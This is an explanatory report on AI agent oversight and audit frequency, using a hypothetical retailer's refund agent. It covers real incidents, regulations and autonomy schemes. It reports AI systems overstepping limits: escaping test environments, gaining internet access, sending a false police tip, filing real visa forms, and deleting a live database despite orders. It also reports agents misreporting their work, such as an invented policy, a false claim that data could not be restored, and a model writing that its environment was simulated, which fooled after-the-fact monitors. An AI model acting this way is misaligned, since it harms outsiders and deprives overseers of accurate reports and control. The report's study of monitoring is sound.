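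Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months after Claude sent it, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police, who had known nothing about it, called the delay unacceptable and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They added that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

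The tip did little harm because the police website filtered it out, not because Anthropic's controls stopped it. An auditor who counted only harmful outcomes would have recorded nothing. The delay was almost as long as the 91 days between the retailer's quarterly audits. With yearly audits, a similar one-off error could go unnoticed for much longer if nobody searched the retailer's logs between audits.

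Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the form failed to load. If so, Claude repeated the same kind of mistake three months later. Catching the mistake soon after it happened in May might have prevented the August applications. Counting only the harm from the first error would leave out this benefit of frequent checks.

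### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its security tests while it added new controls. An automated monitor now checks whether a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each run in the four break-ins involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so staff might well have had time to respond to a live alert. Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to verify before each evaluation that the network is sealed, to state which systems are off limits and to monitor the test as it runs.

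Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that the environment was simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor for the retailer's agent should therefore check each refund against the payment and delivery records instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

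People can also override a monitor that is right. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The retailer's auditor could check a sample of dismissed warnings as well as the ones staff acted on.

Anthropic has also given METR access to records and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models first to selected partners, slowed other releases or paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies responded to the incidents by increasing oversight, though neither has stopped developing more capable models.

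### Whether companies that deploy agents notice sooner

Two incidents in 2025 were discovered much faster, both at companies that sell programming tools built on AI models. In April, customers of Cursor found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told them this was because of a new policy limiting each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Customers complained online and some cancelled. The company corrected the answer within hours of a public complaint, and later began labelling AI replies to support emails.

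In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Lemkin discovered the loss within about a day and publicized it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

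| Incident | Date | Setting | Time to detection | Who detected it | What oversight changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first break-in | January 2026 | Security test built by an outside firm | Six to eight months | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | Much wider search of past records |
| Anthropic, three later break-ins | From April 2026 | Security tests built by the same firm | Up to about four months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Live monitoring and rules for outside testers |
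| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Example tasks on random web pages | More than two months | Anthropic | No live internet in internal evaluations for now |
| Cursor, invented policy | April 2025 | Customer support | Within hours of a public complaint | Customers | Labels on AI replies |
| Replit, deleted database | July 2025 | A customer's live project | About a day | The customer | Separate test and live databases |

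The table does not show that deployers are better at noticing faults. Customers found both of the deployers' incidents because they were using the agent and the fault affected them directly. OpenAI similarly recognized its faulty GPT-4o update within about three days, while millions of people were using it. At Anthropic, the agents' actions affected outsiders who did not know an agent was involved, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice.

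The retailer's customers will probably report failed refunds but not refunds that are too large. If the agent misused another company's website, the retailer might not hear about it unless that company investigated. Complaints can therefore justify fewer checks for some faults, but the retailer would still need to search its logs for the others.

The two deployer cases are also unusually visible. The comparison omits incidents that no customer noticed, and few deployers have the staff or computing power to search hundreds of millions of records for them. Developers, too, largely choose what to disclose. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune, but comparing that number with Anthropic's is of little use without knowing how many records each company searched. An auditor could ask for that figure alongside the incidents.

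Disclosure may become less voluntary. Cross reports that a White House task force has told AI companies to disclose unauthorized agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional".

### The European Commission's response

In October, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

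By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin as early as this month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Whether the law applies is less certain. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute its reach, and some argue that a research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the Commission could oversee a model once it was on the market but not the tests in which all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened.

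## How often current rules and standards require another look

Several sets of rules clearly cover AI systems already in use, though lawyers may disagree about whether EU law covers developers' internal tests. The main AI rules and standards require a new check on a set date, after a change, or after an incident. A rule could also base checks on an organization's rating, but none of these does. The retailer wants a good record to allow longer gaps between checks, and none of them permits that.

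Most of these rules would not apply to the retailer directly. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and refunding shoppers is unlikely to count as one. The laws on the most capable models apply to the developer. The retailer's quarterly audits therefore probably come from a contract or its own policy, and it could legally switch to yearly ones.

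### The intervals compared

The table covers the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act's rules on models such as GPT and Claude. It also includes California's 2025 law on the most capable models (SB 53), certification to ISO/IEC 42001, and the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for AI in medical devices.

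| Rule or standard | Check on a set date | Check after a change | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most 4 or 5 years, depending on the type of system | New assessment after a "substantial modification" | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure |
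| EU code of practice, riskiest models | Review of the safety framework every 12 months; updated report on the most capable models every 6 months | Updated report if a change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53, large developers | Review of the safety framework every year; summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | New report for each new or substantially modified model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
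| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Surveillance audit every year; recertification every 3 years | New risk assessment for significant changes | None |
| FDA change plans | None | New submission for significant changes outside the plan | Usually 30 days, under the general rules for medical devices |

The incident deadlines require a report, not an audit, so someone still has to decide whether to investigate.

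The checks scheduled for fixed dates mostly examine documents and procedures. Most checks of a system's behavior happen only after somebody notices a change and decides that it matters. That is a weakness for AI agents, because they can change without anyone intending or announcing it.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, a separate standard for certification bodies, requires the yearly visit for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 only requires internal audits at "planned intervals", which the organization chooses. To keep a certificate, the retailer would need to have its management system audited at least once a year, but the visits would not have to include any attacks on the agent. AIUC-1, the standard for agents, adds these attacks every quarter. The AIUC-1 certificate reflects the yearly audit, so a customer should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

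### Which changes count under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the retailer let its refund agent decide which customers could buy on credit, the agent would probably become high-risk. The retailer would then take on the legal duties of a provider because it had changed the agent's purpose.

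For credit scoring and most other high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems. They receive no outside certificate that could expire, so they must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. They must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. The Act requires a written plan for this post-market monitoring but sets no interval for reviewing the data.

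A company that uses a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a yearly audit, because an auditor who came every December could find that the company had legally deleted everything from before June.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were late. The proposal would have started them no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

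### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's approach is more practical for a system that changes often. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
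- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

The retailer's auditor could adopt the same idea. The plan might let the retailer move to a newer version of the same model without a new audit if that version passed specified regression tests, no payment limit changed, and the retailer could restore the old version within an hour. Raising the refund limit would still need an audit. The retailer would get fewer audits because it had specified and tested a particular change, not because of its reputation.

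Setting the pass mark before seeing any results would make it harder for the retailer to loosen the standard a little each month. The plan would also reserve audits for changes that nobody had foreseen.

However, the retailer would find such a plan harder to write than a device manufacturer, which knows what it intends to change. The retailer usually cannot see what the developer has changed inside a model, so it could describe an update only as "the next version" and would have to rely almost entirely on its tests. The FDA's guidance favours specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan that accepted any future model would depart from the original idea. Because the retailer would run the tests itself, an auditor would need to repeat some of them to check the reported results.

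### What developers must repeat

The EU code combines fixed dates with triggers more fully than the other rules in the table. A developer must update its risk report if it has reason to think the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, perhaps because the model has gained new tools or a serious incident has occurred. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

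The code waives the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. These exceptions depend on the model rather than the developer's record. They are sensible as long as the developer can tell whether a model has changed, but Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 show that a developer can take weeks to notice a change.

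California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they notify the office of another "reasonable" schedule. A developer could try to use this flexibility to report less often, although the law does not make a good record a reason to do so.

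California's SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Developers' safety policies have scheduled reviews in several ways. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 of that policy, in February 2026, instead committed the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies on triggers, such as a new frontier model or a significant change in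 how people can use an existing one.

A schedule based on training compute works only while capability depends mainly on training compute. Better tools can make an agent much more capable without any additional training compute, so they would not trigger a new review. Regular reports avoid this problem, but they can arrive months after a change. None of these policies would require a test of the retailer's agent, because they concern the developer's models and the most severe risks.

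### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of oversight for frontier models. Companies should have internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

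The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on the following, according to Stan:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

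The controls must include monitoring to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of this kind over the summer.

Neither the published list of deadlines nor Mascellino's account of the accord gives an interval between audits. Stan points out that there is also no deadline for finishing the first audits. A company could therefore keep its December promise by signing a contract with an auditor, then wait a year for the first findings. Desai adds that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess the companies or how to handle conflicts of interest.

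The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The best time to set an audit interval may be now, while the companies are negotiating with their auditors, because the auditors will later have clients they could lose.

One signatory, Anthropic, has gone further than occasional audits. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator investigating Anthropic's security incidents, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and it thinks they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

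METR's work at Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent so far to the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. If evaluators can see what is happening every day, the interval between formal audits matters less. But METR works there by agreement and can only report what it finds, while the inspectors' regulator can shut down a reactor.

Frequent access would not help if the evaluators used outdated tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditing contracts should therefore specify how often auditors must run their tests and how often they must revise them.

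### How internal auditors choose intervals

Internal auditors have long audited the riskier parts of an organization more often. Gomez and colleagues describe the usual practice as auditing high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. These intervals are customary, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, the main professional body, prescribes no fixed ones.

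Customary audit schedules support the retailer's request more than most of the other evidence does. Formal audits every quarter or half-year are rare even in high-risk industries, according to Gomez and colleagues, so yearly audits would put the retailer's refund controls on the normal schedule for a high-risk area. However, AI changes faster than most organizations do. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would appear between yearly audits, and seven to ten in the 24 to 36 months between audits of a low-risk area.

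Auditors separately decide how often to reconsider the plan. The institute's standards require them to reassess the organization's risks at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing the assessment at least every quarter where conditions change quickly. Quarterly reviews would be inexpensive for the retailer. If it raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 in May, its auditor could reclassify refunds as high-risk at the next review and audit them sooner, without auditing everything else more often.

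Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers need several schedules at once, because each has a different weakness:

| Type of audit | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Governance and stable controls | Findings about models can be out of date for months |
| Quarterly or half-yearly | Models and fast-changing controls, especially after an incident | Repeated work for the same staff |
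| Event-triggered | Unexpected incidents and rapid changes | Gives only limited assurance and interrupts other work |
| Continuous and automated | Logs, access controls and other technical safeguards | Expensive to set up, and the checking software needs its own checks |

Even an event-triggered audit is slow. Gomez and colleagues describe "rapid" reviews that take six to eight weeks, about half the average time between major model releases. The retailer would need a faster way to decide whether to accept a monthly provider update, such as an automated test that could finish the same day. The rapid review would be more useful for finding out why a bad update had passed the test.

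The paper's main warning is about the burden on staff. A formal audit can last several weeks, and an event-triggered one may begin just as staff are dealing with the incident that caused it. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend frequent audits only for the areas that change fastest or could do the most harm.

The paper compares the options using reasoning and practice in other industries, and nobody has tested its combination of schedules at an AI company. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues, who reviewed 87 papers and held workshops for NIST, still listed the best monitoring frequency and the balance between automated monitoring and human checks as open questions. The three-, six- and twelve-month intervals in current AI rules are therefore best understood as practical compromises, not measurements of how quickly AI risks change.

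### Rewarding organizations for a good record

An FDA pilot called Pre-Cert is the closest a regulator has come to the retailer's proposal for software. In 2017 the agency chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, to help design a system in which it would assess a software developer as a whole. A company that showed "organizational excellence" in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity could then release some lower-risk medical software after a shorter FDA review or none.

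The argument for Pre-Cert was similar to the retailer's. Software changes too quickly for a regulator to examine every version, and a company's habits affect all its products. The main safeguard was data on how each product performed in real use, which would let the FDA check its judgement of the company. Critics, including three US senators, questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority for the scheme and how it would measure excellence objectively.

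The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would require new legislation. The full scheme never operated, so it provides no evidence on whether products from approved companies would have been safer. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve change control plans, thereby allowing lighter review of specific, tested changes but not of trusted companies.

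Certification bodies give some credit for maturity. For quality, environmental and workplace-safety certificates, International Accreditation Forum rules let them shorten an audit by up to 30 per cent, and a mature management system is one of the accepted reasons. Auditors still come every year, which limits the damage if the maturity rating is wrong, because even a shortened audit can uncover a serious problem. The retailer could ask for the same concession, although a shorter audit is more likely to miss something.

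The rule for well-rated US banks is the clearest example outside AI of a good record lengthening the time between examinations, though a bank needs more than a good rating to qualify.

### Letting an agent earn autonomy

Other proposals would reduce human supervision as the agent's own record improves, instead of rewarding the organization. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Its five levels range from the user directing all the work to the user only observing. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework (2026), an agent starts as an "intern" that can only observe and report, and can rise to "principal" if it performs well, passes security tests and gets human approval.

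The best argument for earned autonomy is that agents produce far more evidence than audits do. Four clean audits can rule out very little. But if reviewers check n randomly chosen refunds and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

3/n

A run of 3,000 correct refunds would show that fewer than about one in 1,000 is wrong. A supervisor who reads 200 a day could check all 3,000 in 15 working days.

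The calculation assumes that the supervisor notices every wrong refund and that the agent stays the same, and either assumption may fail. If the supervisor catches only half of the wrong refunds, the retailer needs 6,000 checks, which take 30 working days. If the developer also updates the model every month, the agent will change after about 21 working days, before the retailer has finished the checks needed to relax oversight.

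A good record on one kind of task is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on another. Thousands of correct $20 refunds do not show how it will handle a $2,000 one, which is more likely to attract fraud. The retailer should therefore raise the limit in small steps and test the agent on larger claims before each one.

California's handling of driverless cars shows how a regulator can take back autonomy it has granted. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

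On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep testing with safety drivers. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It also said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video where the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the full video.

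Separate permits let the department restore human supervision without banning all of Cruise's work. But the decision took 22 days, partly because the department relied on Cruise for information. The retailer's payment system could respond much faster by automatically lowering the refund limit when a planted error got through or a customer reported a serious fault. An auditor should be able to read the underlying logs without asking the retailer for them.

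Earned autonomy would be more practical if the retailer kept the agent on one date-stamped version of the model. If it did so for six months, even 30 working days of checks would take up only about a quarter of that time. The retailer could then let the agent approve larger refunds until it changed versions, when it would return to the lower limit.
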